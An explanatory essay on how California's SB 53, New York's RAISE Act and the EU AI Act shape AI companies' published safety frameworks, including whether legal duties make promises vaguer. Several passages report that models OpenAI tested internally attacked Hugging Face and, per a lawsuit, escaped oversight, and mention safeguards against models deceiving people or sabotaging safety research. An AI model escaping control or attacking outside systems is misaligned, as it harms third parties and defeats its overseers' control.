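
In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that made New York's RAISE Act much more like California's SB 53. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking the California law, with a few important differences. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

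| Law | Duties begin | Penalties possible from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* |

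The European penalties are far larger. A company with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, could owe just over $2 billion.

### What companies published

The laws have not obviously led any company to publish its first framework. Twelve developers had published one as of September 2026, the same number as before any of these duties applied. The main companies that have not published one are Chinese or European, and some may be too small for SB 53 to cover or may train models below its computing threshold. Mistral, one of these companies, signed the EU code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it.

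The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which already had frameworks, published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. The index is the closest thing so far to a study of compliance. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

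Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified.

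Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It did so openly, but the law did not require it to give reasons because the promise was in its voluntary policy. A company that splits its commitments between two documents can keep its most ambitious promises outside the duty to comply.

OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and its new Frontier Governance Framework as a document about "specific regulatory obligations" (OpenAI, 2026).

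Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules an overreach. Both companies are still subject to the act, and their decisions about the code are weak evidence of the quality of their safety work.

### Why legal duties can make promises vaguer

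A law that requires AI companies to publish their safety policies should help outsiders, because a covered company can no longer avoid scrutiny by having no policy. But if the law also requires the company to follow what it publishes, the company has a reason to promise less.

Suppose a company gains 3 points of goodwill from a precise promise and 1 from a vague one, but would lose 10 points of reputation if it broke the precise promise. One company has a 10 percent chance of breaking it and another has a 5 percent chance. Without a law, their expected gains from the precise promise are 2 and 2.5. Both exceed the 1 point from a vague promise, so both companies make the precise one.

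If a law adds fines, legal costs and bad publicity worth another 15, the expected gains fall to 0.5 and 1.75. The first company now prefers vague wording, while the more reliable one stays precise. Precise promises become rarer but better evidence that a company expects to keep them. Whether the public gains overall depends on how many careful companies also choose vague wording because their lawyers are nervous.

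The first public dispute over SB 53 showed that vague wording can be useful. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The model had reached the framework's High threshold for hacking, and the group argued that this required extra protection against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

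OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It believed this model could not, but admitted it had no definitive test for that ability and called its own wording "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public ruling has settled the matter.

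The dispute came from outside the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted much the same in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), pointing out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### One promise before and after

Three months after the accusation, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its official framework under SB 53. Readers can compare the new framework's rules with those in the 2025 Preparedness Framework.

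| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a release | Required at the High capability threshold until safeguards are sufficient | Required if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" |
| Safeguards during development | Required at the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans a release | No separate rule, but development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
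| Protection against misbehaviour by models with High hacking ability | Specific safeguards, though OpenAI disputes when they apply | "Appropriate safety mitigations" |

The newer release rule is vaguer because OpenAI alone decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, whereas outsiders can argue about whether a model has reached a published capability threshold. Under the newer document, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice. The document mainly covers models released to the public and applies to internal models only in some cases. Two months later, models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face.

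The law is almost certainly why this document exists, since OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements. European law probably also explains part of the new wording, because the EU code tells companies to decide whether risks are acceptable. The code doesn't explain why OpenAI left out a separate rule on safeguards during development, since it covers development too.

Fear of liability would explain that omission, and the timing fits. However, OpenAI did not withdraw the older promise, and it followed the Preparedness Framework when it paused some of its training in August. It may just have wanted a short summary for regulators. xAI's framework is also good evidence that companies can be vague without a law. It lists procedures that xAI "may utilize", and it dates from more than four months before SB 53 took effect.

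OpenAI was more precise about danger thresholds, which both laws specifically cover. It copied its definitions of biological and chemical danger almost word for word and set out three tiers for loss of control. It gave no tiers for harmful manipulation and called its approach "exploratory". Under the EU code, companies should set measurable tiers for every risk they identify. The version OpenAI gave regulators may contain more.

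Regulators could limit vagueness by setting a minimum level of detail for frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. New York might also be able to set a minimum through its power to write rules.

### Laws against deception

California told reporters that the attack on Hugging Face fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which for loss of control of a model means death or bodily injury.

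OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, becoming the first major developer to seek changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The extension would have bound OpenAI's rivals too, and the legislative session had only days left. The request is therefore better evidence that OpenAI wanted common rules than that it would accept stricter rules that applied only to itself.

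Attorney General Rob Bonta, meanwhile, sued OpenAI under older laws. He opened an investigation in August, served a subpoena in September and filed the suit in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while missing signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested these allegations yet.

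Under the unfair competition law, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to. Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 misled customers, the maximum would be $25 million. The law also covers voluntary policies and blog posts, so a company can't escape it by moving a promise out of the framework it must publish by law.

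Other states have made similar claims. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes Florida's June lawsuit over OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as safe. That case is mostly about harm to individual users, such as from dangerous medical advice, so it may reveal little about how courts would treat a promise to control catastrophic risk. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states led by the Iowa Attorney General wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection laws.

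Federal regulators have a longer record of acting against exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners to schools, of overstating how well the scanners detected weapons. Evolv settled, and some schools won the right to cancel their contracts. The same year, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

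Those cases concerned what a company's technology could do or how the company was already using it, which investigators could check. A promise about future conduct is harder to challenge because a company can honestly change its mind. The FTC's privacy cases are closer to this kind of promise. In 2014 the agency took action against Snapchat for promising that messages would disappear even though recipients could easily save them. The agency could act because Snapchat had made a definite claim.

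Investors can also sue over false safety statements outside a prospectus, but they generally have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. General phrases such as "we take safety seriously" carry as little legal risk here as in a prospectus. Laws against deception therefore discourage outright lies but, like SB 53, favour companies that promise nothing specific.

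### Separating the laws from everything else

SB 53 took effect less than a year ago, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months ago. Companies knew the laws were coming and began changing their documents beforehand, so no single date separates the periods before and after the laws. Lawmakers also modelled the laws on what companies already did. Anthropic described SB 53 as formalising practices that responsible companies "already voluntarily follow", so a company can comply fully without having changed much.

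Comparing companies covered by the laws with others doesn't solve the problem. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the average AI Safety Index score of the five American companies fell by 0.08 points, while the average for Z.ai and DeepSeek fell by 0.40. This difference of about 0.3 points is weak evidence that SB 53 had an effect, because the second group has only two companies, both in another country, and much of their decline may reflect changes in how reviewers graded them.

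Other pressures changed at the same time, and any of them could have changed what companies published. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. Companies therefore had some reason to doubt that SB 53 would last. By the summer of 2026 they were also dealing with a new White House order, the Hugging Face attack and, in Anthropic's case, preparations to sell shares.

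New York could provide a better test. If its regulators require numerical thresholds for a particular danger, and companies add them for that danger but not for others, the rule will be the most likely cause.
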